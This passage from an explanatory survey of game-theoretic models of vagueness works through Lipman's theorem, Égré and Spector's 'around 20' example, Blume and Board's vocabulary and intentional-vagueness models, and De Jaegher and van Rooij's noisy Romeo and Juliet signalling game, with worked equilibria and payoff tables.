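"Between 5 and 35" is the best truthful "between" statement. A wider interval is less informative, and a narrower one rules out numbers that the speaker thinks possible, which makes $D$ infinite. "Around 20" does better even though it doesn't exclude 0 and 40, because it conveys that the speaker's beliefs have a peak.

Égré and colleagues prove that this effect occurs whatever the listener believed beforehand. Hearing "around $n$" raises the odds of a number nearer $n$ relative to one farther away, while "between" leaves the relative odds of any two numbers inside the interval unchanged. The effect grows if the listener also considers why the speaker didn't say "between", since the most likely reason is that her beliefs have a peak.

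The result depends on some choices in the model, including the range of distances. Égré and colleagues report an experiment in which people took "around $n$" to cover a much narrower range than 0 to $2n$. They suggest that people leave out numbers with negligible probability. A slightly narrower reading would help the speaker here. If the listener expects a distance of at most 15, $D$ falls to 0.46. But if he expects at most 10, he rules out 5 and 35, and $D$ becomes infinite.

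The argument also depends heavily on the infinite penalty. "Between 15 and 25" has a 96% chance of being true, and a listener who accepts a small chance of error would learn a great deal from it. Égré and colleagues treat the penalty as a way to enforce the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quality, under which speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for.

The measure $D$ also counts more accurate beliefs as a gain for the listener, whether or not they change what he does. If he has to guess the number and his loss is the squared error, as in the roof example, he guesses 20 after either statement, so the vague word doesn't help him. It would help a caterer who wants to order a fixed menu for 15 to 25 people if the number of guests is more likely than not to be in that range. He puts the probability at 0.52 after "around 20" and at 0.43 after "between 5 and 35",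 so he makes the right decision only after the vague statement.

Égré and colleagues offer the example only as proof that a vague expression can sometimes work better than its precise alternatives. Égré and Spector conjecture that every vague term does so in some context, and they work through "tall" as a second case. If heights from 150 to 200 cm in steps of 5 cm are equally likely, and so are the possible thresholds for "tall", then a listener who hears "tall" should think 200 cm eleven times as likely as 150 cm. They haven't proved the general claim, and words such as "game" or "justice", which are vague along many dimensions, would be harder to model.

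### What it costs to report a belief

This result seems to contradict Lipman's theorem, but Égré and Spector explain that it doesn't. Their speaker can follow a definite rule that takes her from her beliefs to a message. Consider speakers who have ruled out 0 and 40 but nothing else, and who talk to a listener who takes words literally. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a speaker gives to exactly 20, $p_5$ the total she gives to 15 and 25, and so on. From the table, she should prefer "around 20" to "between 5 and 35" whenever

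$$0.34\,p_0+0.11\,p_5 \;>\; 0.17\,p_{10}+0.58\,p_{15}.$$

No sharp boundary separates the numbers of guests that count as "around 20" from those that don't, but one does separate the beliefs that lead the speaker to say "around 20" from those that don't. Égré and Spector therefore call the word vague, while Lipman calls the language precise.

In his postscript, written for the same journal issue as their paper, Lipman applies his reply about poor eyesight to this speaker, treating her belief as the type. Both parties want the listener's belief to be as close to hers as possible, so some definite way of sorting beliefs into expressions must do at least as well as any other. If she also has an expression for every belief, she can report hers exactly and reduce $D$ to zero. Lipman concludes that the advantage of "around" depends on an implicit assumption that reporting probabilities directly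 is harder or takes more effort.

Suppose the speaker says, "I'm 96% sure it was between 15 and 25." The listener gives each of the three middle numbers a probability of 0.32 and spreads the remaining 4% evenly over the other six. $D$ is then 0.24, compared with 0.65 for "around 20". The vague word is better only if the longer sentence carries an extra penalty of about 0.4 on the same scale. Égré and Spector left such sentences out of the comparison because they are cumbersome. They accept that there would be no case for the vague word if speakers could describe their probabilities in full without any penalty.

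A stated probability is therefore a precise message. "There is a 70% chance of rain" expresses uncertainty about the weather but makes clear how confident the speaker is. "It will probably rain" also leaves the speaker's confidence unclear, because nobody has fixed how likely something must be to count as probable. So speakers can be honest about their uncertainty without using vague words, as long as they can put a number on it.

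Speakers may not be able to state their exact probabilities. Égré and Spector ask whether people know their own probabilities exactly, and they describe vague words as a way to convey probabilistic information without stating probabilities. Lipman agrees that the theorem, when applied to beliefs, describes real speakers badly. He takes this as support for his original claim that standard models leave out whatever makes vague language useful. The two sides agree on the mathematics but still lack a good account of what makes precision difficult.

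### When some speakers lack the words

*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) shows that vague communication can arise without any cost of reporting beliefs. In its model, only the sender knows which messages she is able to use.

Their simplest example fits the builder and the owner if her bias is zero. Every builder can say "damaged". With probability $p$, she also knows the word "structural". A builder who knows only "damaged" uses it for every roof, and one who knows both words keeps "structural" for damage above a cutoff. In equilibrium the cutoff is

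$$\theta=\frac{4p+\sqrt{9-8p}-3}{4p}.$$

If half of all builders know both words, the cutoff is about 0.618. The owner spends 0.809 after "structural" and 0.427 after "damaged". He settles on 0.427 because he doesn't know whether the builder has both words. If he knew she did, he would take "damaged" to mean damage below 0.618 and spend 0.309. If he knew she had only "damaged", he would learn nothing from it and spend 0.5.

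"Damaged" therefore has no definite range of roofs in this language. It could describe any roof, but a given level of damage below 0.618 is twice as likely as a given level above 0.618. No builder randomises, because the damage and her vocabulary fully determine her choice of word. The owner cares only about the damage, but he can't separate its effect on the word from the effect of her vocabulary.

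Blume and Board show that this happens quite generally. Suppose one kind of sender has exactly one more message than another, uses all her messages, and gets a different action with each. Then the receiver would respond differently to at least one message if he knew the sender's vocabulary. The receiver's competence also matters in a second example, where he sometimes knows which words the sender has. She can't tell whether he does, so she doesn't know what action her message will produce. According to the abstract of the published version, *Language Barriers* (2013), indeterminate meaning of this kind is optimal in games of common interest.

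Lipman's first theorem holds in the roof example, since randomising still brings no gain, but his second fails. It requires the builder to use the same word for types that call for the same spending. A roof with damage of 0.8 needs the same repairs whether or not the builder knows the word "structural", so both kinds of builder would have to call it "damaged", and likewise every other roof. "Structural" would fall out of use, and the owner's average loss would rise from 0.061 to 0.083, the loss under pooling. Lipman's proof has the builder switch words, which isn't always possible here because the builder may not know the other word.

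This also weakens Lipman's reply that speakers who differ could ignore their personal habits, because a speaker can ignore a habit but not a gap in her vocabulary. Lipman acknowledges that Blume and Board's approach avoids his objection about reporting beliefs, although he finds Égré and Spector's account of vague words very natural.

### Context and search

Context can make a vague expression more useful than an exact figure, but the advantage need not come from its vagueness. Égré and colleagues take an example from Veltman, in which someone asks how fast a runner is over the steeplechase. A listener who knows nothing about steeplechase times learns more from "very fast" than from "11 minutes 12 seconds", because "very fast" compares the runner with others. He would also learn what he wants to know from "faster than nine runners in ten", which makes the comparison precisely.

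People may apply the same word by different standards. Égré and colleagues cite evidence from Verheyen and others that people apply "tall" and "heavy" partly by comparison with their own height and weight. Reiter and colleagues, whose work van Deemter cites, found that some people take "evening" to begin at dinner time and others at sunset. Lipman's separate cutoffs for each context don't help a listener who can't tell which standard the speaker has used.

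Van Deemter's story of the emperor looking for a tall thief starts from this situation. He adapted it from a story by Rohit Parikh, in which Ann asks Bob to fetch a book and tells him that it is blue, although they disagree about which books count as blue. Suppose Bob considers 20 of her 100 books blue and searches those first. If the book is among them, he searches about 10 on average. If it isn't, he searches all 20 and then about 40 of the rest. Without the hint, he would search about 50 on average. The hint therefore saves him time on average if the chance that the book is among his 20 exceeds 20%, the chance it would have of being among 20 books picked at random.

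Ann's hint therefore has to meet only a very low standard. Égré and colleagues point out that Parikh compares using the word with leaving it out, whereas they compare a vague word with precise alternatives. Van Deemter goes further than Parikh by showing that the searcher gains from treating the word as a matter of degree. He says his argument doesn't contradict Lipman's theorem because it drops two of the theorem's assumptions. He doesn't model vagueness as random word choice and, more importantly, he doesn't assume that the listener knows the speaker's rule for using words.

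### Which premise each account gives up

Only Blume and Board produce a strict gain from unclear meaning in an ordinary equilibrium with common interests. They do so by dropping the premise that every type of sender can use every word, and their result overturns the second theorem.

Égré and his co-authors don't refute either theorem. They change the definition of vagueness, and their vague word does best only because they exclude explicit statements of probability from the alternatives. Van Deemter drops the premise that the listener knows how the speaker uses words, so his argument falls outside equilibrium analysis, in which each party responds to the other's actual strategy. The appeal to context keeps every premise if both parties know the context. If one of them doesn't, it becomes a version of van Deemter's case or of Blume and Board's.

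In each of these accounts, both parties would accept a more precise language if it took no effort to adopt. In the roof example, teaching every builder the word "structural" would cut the average loss from 0.061 to 0.021. The speaker at the party would gladly state her probabilities if doing so took no effort, and Ann would gladly agree with Bob on what counts as blue. Bias is different because a biased builder would have a reason to exaggerate even with a perfect vocabulary.

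## How an unreliable message can keep communication honest

### Where the proof stops working

The first step of Lipman's proof, that the best pair of strategies is an equilibrium, relies on the sender and receiver having the same payoff. When their interests conflict, a change that raises the sender's payoff can lower the receiver's, so the sender might abandon the outcome that is best for the two of them together.

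De Jaegher and van Rooij adapted the Romeo and Juliet game from the economist Joseph Farrell, and it is small enough to check completely. As before, Juliet is equally likely to love Romeo or to be merely fond of him. After hearing from her, Romeo can treat her as a lover, treat her as a friend, or stay undecided. Each cell lists Juliet's payoff first and Romeo's second.

| | Lover | Friend | Undecided |
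|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet loves him | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Juliet is fond of him | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |

Romeo wants to match his behaviour to Juliet's feelings. If he can't tell what they are, he prefers to stay undecided, which gives him a certain payoff of 2. Juliet always wants him to treat her as a lover, and she likes indecision least.

Suppose Juliet is always honest and Romeo always believes her. On average, she gets 1.5 and he gets 3. No other pair of strategies gives Romeo as much, and none gives the two of them a higher total. But when Juliet is merely fond of Romeo, she gets 0 for admitting it and 1 for claiming to love him. If she always claims to love him and he still believes her, her average rises to 2 while his falls to 1.5. If they shared the same payoff, any gain for her would also be a gain for him, so a pair of strategies that she could improve on by lying could not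 be the best pair.

### What clear messages allow

We assume for now that Romeo hears every word correctly. If Juliet follows a definite rule, she says either different things in the two cases or the same thing in both. Different messages would reveal her feelings, so a fond Juliet would copy the one that means love. The only stable rule is therefore to say the same thing in both cases, which is called pooling. Romeo then stays undecided and gets 2, because he would average only 1.5 by always treating her as a lover or always as a friend. Juliet averages −0.5.

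In the equilibrium with random wording described earlier, a fond Juliet claims to love Romeo half the time. He treats her as a friend if she says "I like you". If she says "I love you", he tosses a coin between treating her as a lover and staying undecided. A false declaration therefore brings her 1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages to 0, the same as she gets for telling the truth. Juliet's average payoff is 0.75 and Romeo's is 2.25.

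Both parties do better than under pooling, the only equilibrium with precise messages. So random wording can beat every precise equilibrium when interests conflict, even without noise.

The other step in Lipman's proof fails here too. He lets a sender who randomises settle on one of her definite rules, at no loss to anyone. Juliet is indifferent between her rules, but Romeo would respond differently if she settled on one. If she settled on honesty, he would trust every declaration, and she would then want to lie. If she settled on always declaring her love, he would stay undecided, and they would be back at pooling.

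De Jaegher and van Rooij find this equilibrium unsatisfactory, but they mention a defence of it. The game theorist John Harsanyi interpreted such equilibria as descriptions of large populations. Some Juliets are a little more trustworthy than others and some Romeos a little more trusting, so each person strictly prefers one action and only the population looks random. De Jaegher and van Rooij reply that this adds new features to the game. It does, but real people surely differ in these ways, so the mixed equilibrium is harder to dismiss than they suggest.

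### Adding the noise

Now suppose that Juliet's words reach Romeo unreliably, with the following probabilities, which both of them know.

| Juliet says | Romeo hears "I love you" | Romeo hears "I like you" | Romeo hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| "I like you" | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

De Jaegher and van Rooij show that complete honesty is now an equilibrium, in which Juliet says what she feels. Romeo treats her as a lover if he hears "I love you" and as a friend if he hears "I like you", and he stays undecided if he hears nothing.

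Romeo hears "I love you" with probability 0.45 if Juliet loves him and 0.20 if she doesn't, so when he hears it, the chance that she loves him is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. Treating her as a lover is then worth 3 × 0.69, or about 2.08, compared with 2 for staying undecided and 0.92 for treating her as a friend. If he hears nothing, the chance that she loves him is 0.55/0.83, or about 0.66. Treating her as a lover is then worth 1.99, so he prefers to stay undecided. "I like you" can only come from a fond Juliet, so he treats her as a friend and gets 3.

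If Juliet loves him, saying so is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 to her, since she gets nothing when the message is lost. Saying "I like you" would be worth 0.20 × 3 + 0.52 × 1 = 1.12. A fond Juliet compares

$$0.20\times 1+0.52\times 0+0.28\times(-1)=-0.08$$

for the truth with

$$0.45\times 1+0.55\times(-1)=-0.10$$

for a false declaration. Keeping quiet would leave Romeo undecided for certain, which is worth 0 to a Juliet who loves him and −1 to one who doesn't. Honesty is strictly best in both cases, and nobody has to toss a coin.

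The noise makes "I love you" a gamble between Juliet's favourite response and her least favourite. "I like you" is lost less often, and Romeo sometimes mistakes it for a declaration of love. A Juliet who is only fond of Romeo does slightly better with "I like you", while a Juliet in love has enough to gain from "I love you" to take the risk.

The margins are very thin, though. If the probabilities for "I like you" stay fixed, honest communication works only if the chance that "I love you" gets through is between 0.44 and 0.46. Above that range, a fond Juliet would lie. Below it, so many declarations would go missing that Romeo would treat silence as a sign of love. Other kinds of noise leave more room for error but lower Juliet's average payoff. For example, if "I love you" gets through one time in five and "I like you" half the time, with no mishearing, a fond Juliet prefers the truth by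 0.10 instead of 0.02, but Juliet's average payoff is only 0.05.

### Who gains from it

The noisy equilibrium gives Juliet an average payoff of (1.35 − 0.08)/2 = 0.635. Romeo averages 2.45 when she loves him and 2.12 when she doesn't, or 2.285 overall.

| | Juliet's average | Romeo's average |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty with clear messages (not an equilibrium) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Clear messages, random wording | 0.75 | 2.25 |
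| Noisy messages, honest wording | 0.635 | 2.285 |
| Pooling | −0.5 | 2 |

With noise, Romeo and Juliet both do much better than under pooling. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, Romeo does slightly better and Juliet does worse. De Jaegher and van Rooij write that noise may leave the players better off than an equilibrium without it, but in this example both players benefit only if the alternative is pooling.

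Different noise wouldn't solve this problem for Juliet. Let $q$ be the chance that "I love you" gets through and $\ell$ the chance that it gets lost. Let $a$ be the chance that Romeo hears "I like you" as "I love you", and $c$ the chance that "I like you" gets lost. The honest equilibrium requires

$$q\ge 2a,\qquad \ell\le 2c,\qquad a-c\ge q-\ell.$$

The first condition ensures that Romeo believes a declaration, the second that he doesn't infer love from silence, and the third that a fond Juliet is honest. Together, the first two imply that $a-c$ is at most half of $q-\ell$. The third can then hold only if $q\le\ell$, which means that "I love you" must get lost at least as often as it gets through.

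If Romeo never mistakes "I love you" for "I like you", Juliet's average payoff is $\tfrac12(3q+a-c)$. Since $q$ can't exceed one half and $a-c$ can't exceed zero, she gets at most 0.75, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. Allowing for that mistake doesn't raise this limit. De Jaegher and van Rooij note that if Juliet could openly choose the noise, she would make it come as close as possible to reproducing the mixed equilibrium. But if the noise reproduces it exactly, she and Romeo are indifferent again. The strict incentives that make noise attractive therefore lower Juliet's payoff.

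Noise does better in Crawford and Sobel's model. Blume and colleagues studied a channel that occasionally replaces the sender's message with a random one, without the receiver being able to tell. They proved that, with equally likely types and quadratic losses, a small enough error rate improves on the best precise equilibrium at almost every bias, and that some error rate does as well as any communication device could. When the builder's bias is 0.25, precise messages allow only pooling, and the owner's average loss is 0.0833. If the channel replaces one report in ten, their construction has builders who find damage above 1/6 all send one reserved message out of a continuum, while the rest spread their reports over all the other messages. A random error almost never produces the reserved message, so the owner trusts it and spends 0.583. Any other message may come from a nearly sound roof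 or from an error, so he spends 0.25. A builder who finds damage of exactly 1/6 wants him to spend 0.417, halfway between the two amounts, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. The owner's average loss falls to 0.0625, and the builder's falls by the same amount. At a bias of 0.1, noise can lower the owner's loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

### Noise as a price for being believed

A Juliet in love accepts a channel that loses most of her declarations. De Jaegher (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Rationale for Vagueness*, interpreted such noise as vagueness. In *Error-proneness as a handicap signal*, published the same year, he interpreted it as a handicap that makes the sender credible. In the second interpretation, Romeo reasons that only a Juliet who really loves him would risk her message getting lost.

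An unreliable message can be compared to a costly signal. *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests* (De Jaegher and van Rooij, 2011) gives the example of lighting a cigar with a $100 bill, which credibly shows wealth because a poor person couldn't afford to do it. In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that males grow elaborate ornaments as a handicap that demonstrates their quality to mates.

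Suppose Juliet's messages can get lost but Romeo never mishears them. "I love you" gets lost two times in three and "I like you" one time in three. A Juliet who loves Romeo gets 1 for saying so and 2/3 for saying "I like you". A Juliet who is only fond of him gets −1/3 either way, so she is no worse off being honest. Romeo is only just willing to stay undecided when he hears nothing.

These are the lowest loss rates that work. If $L_1$ is the loss rate for "I love you" and $L_2$ the rate for "I like you", a fond Juliet is honest only if $-L_2\ge 1-2L_1$, and Romeo, hearing nothing, stays undecided only if $L_1\le 2L_2$. Together these conditions give $L_1\ge\tfrac23$ and $L_2\ge\tfrac13$. At the lowest rates, Juliet's average payoff is 0.33 and Romeo's is 2.5, so he does better than with the mixture of loss and mishearing, and she does worse. De Jaegher and van Rooij prove more generally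 that the message the sender is tempted to misuse must get lost more often than the other.

The handicap reading is correct, but the risk is equally bad for both types of Juliet. Honesty is possible because the Juliet who loves Romeo has more to gain. Compared with being treated as a friend, she loses 1 if Romeo is undecided, whether she loves him or not. If he treats her as a lover, she gains 2 if she loves him but only 1 if she doesn't. De Jaegher and van Rooij discuss this possibility for costly signals in general, where it is known as the differential-benefits version of the theory.

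Making communication wasteful would not be enough to keep Juliet honest. If both messages got lost equally often, at a rate $L$, a fond Juliet would get $-L$ for the truth and $1-2L$ for a lie, so she would lie at any loss rate below 100%. This fits Penn and Számadó's argument in *The Handicap Principle* (2019) that biologists were wrong to accept the idea that signals are honest because they are costly. Their criticism doesn't affect the result for Romeo and Juliet, which follows from the payoffs alone, but it does mean that the analogy with Zahavi's theory gives the result no extra support.

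Noise also differs from burning money in that everyone can see a banknote burn, but Romeo has no obvious way of knowing how much risk Juliet took.

### Speaking clearly in secret

De Jaegher and van Rooij acknowledge that Romeo has to observe that Juliet is using a noisy system with the right error rates. Otherwise, she could pretend to use it while making sure that he hears "I love you". In their general model, they simply assume that the receiver knows how noisy each message is.

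In the worked example, if Juliet could secretly guarantee that her declaration got through, her payoff from making it would be 1 instead of −0.08 if she were fond of Romeo, and 3 instead of 1.35 if she were in love. Both types would therefore speak clearly, so Romeo would learn nothing from "I love you" and would stay undecided.

Juliet doesn't need a perfectly clear channel to break the equilibrium. It breaks down once the chance of getting through exceeds 0.46, so saying "I love you" twice is enough. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.55, at least one gets through about 70% of the time, which is worth 0.40 to a fond Juliet. Romeo also has a reason to undermine the noise. When he catches nothing, he would naturally ask what she said, and if Juliet expects him to ask, she no longer faces the risk that kept her honest.

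The same problem affects the noisy channel between the builder and the owner. A builder who finds serious damage wants to bypass the noise, because an error makes the owner spend 0.25 when she wants him to spend more. If all such builders bypassed it, the other messages would come only from builders who found damage below 1/6, and the owner would spend about 0.08 when he heard one. Builders who found damage just below 1/6 would then exaggerate, with no noise to deter them, and only pooling would remain.

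Getting a noisy language started is another difficulty. Suppose Romeo expects Juliet's words to mean nothing and receives one unreliable "I love you". De Jaegher and van Rooij point out that he can't conclude anything from it, because a fond Juliet would have wanted to send it too. The declaration becomes credible only if he knows that she could have sent a suitably noisy "I like you" instead. They suggest that Romeo might drift into the right responses by chance, since he loses nothing by changing how he would respond to messages he never receives. Juliet would then find it worthwhile to send them, but this process could take a very long time.

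Some physical channels do satisfy the requirement. The earliest discussion of useful noise that Blume and colleagues know of is a 1991 example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender dispatches it in only one of two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state, and if it doesn't, he can't tell whether it got lost or never set out. Both parties do better than they could with a reliable messenger. The sender can't make the pigeon more reliable by wanting it to arrive, and the receiver knows this. (She could of course buy a second pigeon, so he also has to know how many she owns.)

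Speech is different because speakers can usually make themselves clearer. De Jaegher and van Rooij consider irony as a possible example of noisy signalling in speech. A Juliet in love might call Romeo a "dreadful guy" and risk him taking it literally. They class this as ambiguity in the linguist's sense, not vagueness, and admit that noisy signalling is very difficult to connect with natural language. Irony also doesn't obviously give Juliet the right incentives, since she can remove most of the risk by smiling.

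Blume and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a vague word may depend on the speaker's habits. Romeo understands "I love you" to mean that Juliet probably loves him, but knows that people occasionally say it to express mere fondness. De Jaegher and van Rooij object that this sounds like the mixed equilibrium again. If a fond Juliet sometimes says "I love you", the uncertainty comes from her choice of words, whereas the noise argument requires that she be honest and that Romeo misinterpret her.

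### What the listener doesn't know about the context

De Jaegher and van Rooij's own answer is that the listener can hear the words perfectly, as long as he sees the context only imperfectly. Suppose Romeo and Juliet have just been on a date. Each had either an excellent time or merely a nice one, and neither can observe how much the other enjoyed it. Juliet says "I love you" if she loves him, but also if she is merely fond of him and had an excellent time. Romeo treats her as a lover only if his own evening was merely nice. If it was excellent, he suspects that she said it only because she enjoyed the evening so much, and he stays undecided.

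Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on random events that may be related. This example, however, works only if the two events are unrelated. Suppose Romeo and Juliet are each equally likely to have an excellent evening or a nice one, and their experiences match with probability $r$. A fond Juliet who had an excellent time is supposed to say "I love you". Romeo will then stay undecided with probability $r$ and otherwise treat her as a lover, so the declaration is worth $1-2r$ to her, compared with 0 for the truth. If $r$ is 0.6, the declaration is worth −0.2, and she prefers to admit that she is only fond of him. After a nice evening, when she is supposed to tell the truth, the declaration would be worth +0.2, so she would lie.

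If their experiences match less often than chance, Juliet has the right incentives but Romeo doesn't. When he hears "I love you" after a nice evening, the chance that she loves him is $1/(2-r)$. This is below two thirds whenever $r$ is below one half, so he would rather stay undecided. The only remaining case is $r=\tfrac12$, where each evening is equivalent to a private coin toss. The outcome is then the mixed equilibrium, which involves the indifference that De Jaegher and van Rooij wanted to avoid.

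They acknowledge this and argue that better examples must exist. By a known theorem, correlated events can reproduce whatever a go-between could achieve by garbling the sender's messages, and the noisy channel with strict incentives is one such go-between. Some pattern of contexts must therefore also give Romeo and Juliet strict reasons to play their parts. But the pattern has to be more complicated than two possible experiences each, and they don't construct one. In their survey from the same year, they nevertheless use the date to illustrate noisy signalling. There, Romeo gets an imperfect cue of whether Juliet had an excellent time, the kind of correlation that their earlier analysis rules out when each experience has only two possible values.

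The context reading does remove one objection, because Juliet has no noisy channel to bypass. Speaking louder or repeating herself doesn't help. She could add that she isn't just saying it because of the evening, but a fond Juliet could say the same, so Romeo can ignore it.

Instead, neither of them can know how the other experienced the context. If a fond Juliet could see that Romeo's evening was merely nice, she would know that he would believe her, and a false declaration would be worth 1. If he could see that hers was merely nice, he would know that a declaration was sincere and would always believe it, which would again tempt her to lie. But people who have just spent an evening together usually have some idea of how it went for the other person. The reading is probably more plausible when the speaker addresses strangers, or writes for readers she will never meet, because she can't see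 what they know about the circumstances in which she chose her words. Even then, what they know has to be related to what she knows in just the right way, and De Jaegher and van Rooij give no example of this from actual language.

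## When a speaker chooses to be vaguer than necessary

Juliet and the builder could choose what to say over a noisy channel, but not how easily one message would be mistaken for another. Speakers often can choose both. Blume and Board retell a scene from the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which George's date invites him up for coffee. He declines because caffeine keeps him awake, and only later realises that she didn't mean coffee. She could have been blunter, but she said what someone offering only coffee would say, and so risked being taken literally.

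In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board assume that some noise in language is unavoidable, and they ask when a speaker will choose to be harder to understand than the noise requires. They drafted the paper in 2008 and published it in 2014 with the same abstract.

### Two kinds of roof

Suppose the roof is one of two types, either sound, so that the owner should spend 0, or ruined, so that he should spend 1. Before he hears from the builder, he gives probability $\theta$ to the roof being ruined. She reports a figure $m$ between 0 and 1, but he sees only a reading $q$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With the usual quadratic loss, he spends an amount equal to the probability that the roof is ruined, given $q$. The builder has a bias of $b$, so she wants him to spend $b$ on a sound roof and $1+b$ on a ruined one.

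If the two kinds of roof lead to different reports, a builder who finds a ruined roof always reports 1. She wants the owner to spend more than 1, but he never does, so she wants him to spend as much as possible. A higher report makes high readings more likely, and the owner spends more when his reading is higher.

A builder who finds a sound roof has a more delicate problem, because her target may lie between the extremes. Call her report $m_0$. If the owner knows that sound roofs produce the report $m_0$ and ruined ones the report 1, a reading of $q$ gives him these odds that the roof is ruined:

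$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-m_0)(2q-1-m_0)}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A report of 0 would be the easiest to tell apart from 1. Given how the owner responds in any equilibrium with communication, he would always want her to report a sound roof as 0. Blume and Board therefore call her intentionally vague if $m_0$ is above 0, and they measure her vagueness by $m_0$.

### How far the report drifts

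Blume and Board solve the case $b=\tfrac12$ exactly. The builder with a sound roof then wants the owner to spend 0.5, which he does when the odds above are even. That happens at the reading

$$q^*=\frac{1+m_0}{2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-m_0}\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

His response is symmetric around this point. A reading slightly above $q^*$ makes him overshoot her target by as much as an equally distant reading below it makes him undershoot. She therefore does best to centre the bell curve on $q^*$. In equilibrium the report she wants to send must also be the one he expects, so $m_0=q^*$, which gives

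$$m_0=1-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}.$$

In their main example, $\theta$ is 3/4 and $\sigma$ is 1/2, so $m_0$ is 0.26. If the owner expected a report of 0, she would prefer to send 0.23. If he expected 0.52, she would prefer 0.19. Only at 0.26 do the two agree. (Blume and Board prove that her expected payoff has a single peak, so there is no better report farther away.)

The owner starts out expecting to spend 0.75, which is more than this builder wants, so she has a reason to tell him something. But a report of 0 would be too informative. Given his equilibrium response, he would spend 0.37 on average after a report of 0, and 0.5 after a report of 0.26. The more convinced he is beforehand that the roof is ruined, the lower her report, until she reports 0 once $\theta$ reaches about 0.88. As $\theta$ falls towards one half, his starting point approaches her target and her report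 approaches 1. At one half or below, no equilibrium with communication exists at this bias.

The formula also implies that a clearer language may not help the owner. The gap between the two reports is proportional to $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the builder moves her report on a sound roof from 0.26 to 0.85, and the two bell curves overlap exactly as much as before. The owner's average loss is 0.125 in both cases. It stays at 0.125 however small the noise becomes, but with no noise at all she could reveal the type of roof and his loss would be zero. More noise starts to hurt him only when $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.67, because her report is then already 0 and she can't offset the extra noise by being less vague.

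### When communication needs the noise

In the two-type game without noise, a builder who finds a sound roof can get the owner to spend 0 by saying so or 1 by claiming that the roof is ruined. She prefers 0 if her bias is at most one half. With precise language, the owner then learns the roof's true condition, and noise can't improve on that.

When her bias is above one half, a builder with a sound roof would rather claim that it is ruined, so precise messages convey nothing. Random wording, which helped Romeo and Juliet, doesn't help here. A builder with a ruined roof always picks the message that makes the owner spend the most. Any other message can come only from a builder with a sound roof, so the owner spends 0 after it. A builder with a sound roof would mix the two messages only if her target lay exactly halfway between 0 and the larger amount. That amount would then have to be twice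 her bias, which is more than 1.

With noise, she can separate herself slightly from the other type. If she reports a figure just below 1, the owner spends only slightly less than $\theta$ on average. Without any information he would spend $\theta$, so she prefers this whenever her target $b$ is below $\theta$. Blume and Board prove that $b<\theta$ is always enough for some communication, and that it is necessary when $\theta$ is at least one half. When $\theta$ is lower, they show that communication requires $b<\tfrac12$. This gives four cases.

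| Bias | Precise language | Noisy language |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ and below $\theta$ | Full revelation | Some communication |
| Below ½ but above $\theta$ | Full revelation | Some communication or none |
| Above ½ but below $\theta$ | Nothing | Some communication |
| Above both | Nothing | Nothing |

Noise makes communication possible only in the third case. There, the owner is already fairly sure that the roof is ruined, and the builder wants him to be somewhat less sure but not to know the truth.

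The second case shows how noise can do harm. Suppose the owner thinks the probability that the roof is ruined is only 0.1, and $\sigma$ is 1. At a bias of 0.13, Blume and Board find two equilibria with communication, in which the builder reports a sound roof as 0 or as 0.27. At a bias of 0.3, they find none. With precise language, the builder would have revealed the type of roof at either bias.

For $\theta=\tfrac34$ and $\sigma=\tfrac12$, solving the equilibrium condition numerically at other biases shows how much the noise is worth.

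| Bias | Report on a sound roof | Owner's average loss with noise | Owner's average loss with precise language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.158 | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.179 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 or more | 1 (pooling) | 0.188 | 0.188 |

At a bias of 0.6, noise reduces the owner's average loss by about a sixth. By the identity for quadratic losses, the builder's average loss falls by the same absolute amount. At a bias of 0.7, the owner's loss falls by only about a twentieth. At biases of one half or less, the harm from noise is much larger than these gains.

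Blume and Board describe the third case as a potential Pareto improvement, in which nobody loses and somebody gains. Again, this holds only before the builder inspects the roof. At a bias of 0.6, the whole benefit goes to a builder who has found a ruined roof, while one who has found a sound roof would rather have the owner ignore her. Under pooling he spends 0.75 for certain, which gives her a loss of 0.0225. Her average loss in the communicative equilibrium is 0.037, mostly because his spending varies.

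### More bias, more vagueness

In the table, the builder's report on a sound roof rises with her bias. To show when this happens in general, Blume and Board define her excess demand for vagueness, $z(b,m)$, as the rate at which she would gain by raising her report slightly above $m$ when the owner expects $m$. She wants to be vaguer than he expects if $z$ is positive and plainer if it is negative. An equilibrium with a report strictly between 0 and 1 must have $z=0$.

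They then imagine that the report changes gradually in the direction she wants, while the owner always responds optimally to the current one:

$$\dot m = z(b,m).$$

An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out. A report slightly above the equilibrium must make her want to be plainer and one slightly below it must make her want to be vaguer, so $z$ has to fall as $m$ rises through the equilibrium. Differentiating the condition $z=0$ gives the effect of a larger bias:

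$$\frac{dm^*}{db}=-\frac{\partial z/\partial b}{\partial z/\partial m}.$$

The numerator is always positive because, if the owner's response stays the same, a builder who wants more spent gains more from a higher report. At a stable equilibrium the denominator is negative, so the whole expression is positive, which means that greater bias makes the builder vaguer.

At an unstable equilibrium, a more biased builder is instead less vague. The report of 0.27 in the example with $\theta=0.1$ and $b=0.13$ is unstable. If the owner came to expect slightly more than 0.27, the builder would want to go higher still, until she pooled at 1, and if he came to expect slightly less, she would go down to 0. Raising the bias to 0.14 lowers this equilibrium report to about 0.13. However, the two parties seem unlikely to settle at such an equilibrium, since any small mistake would move them away from it.

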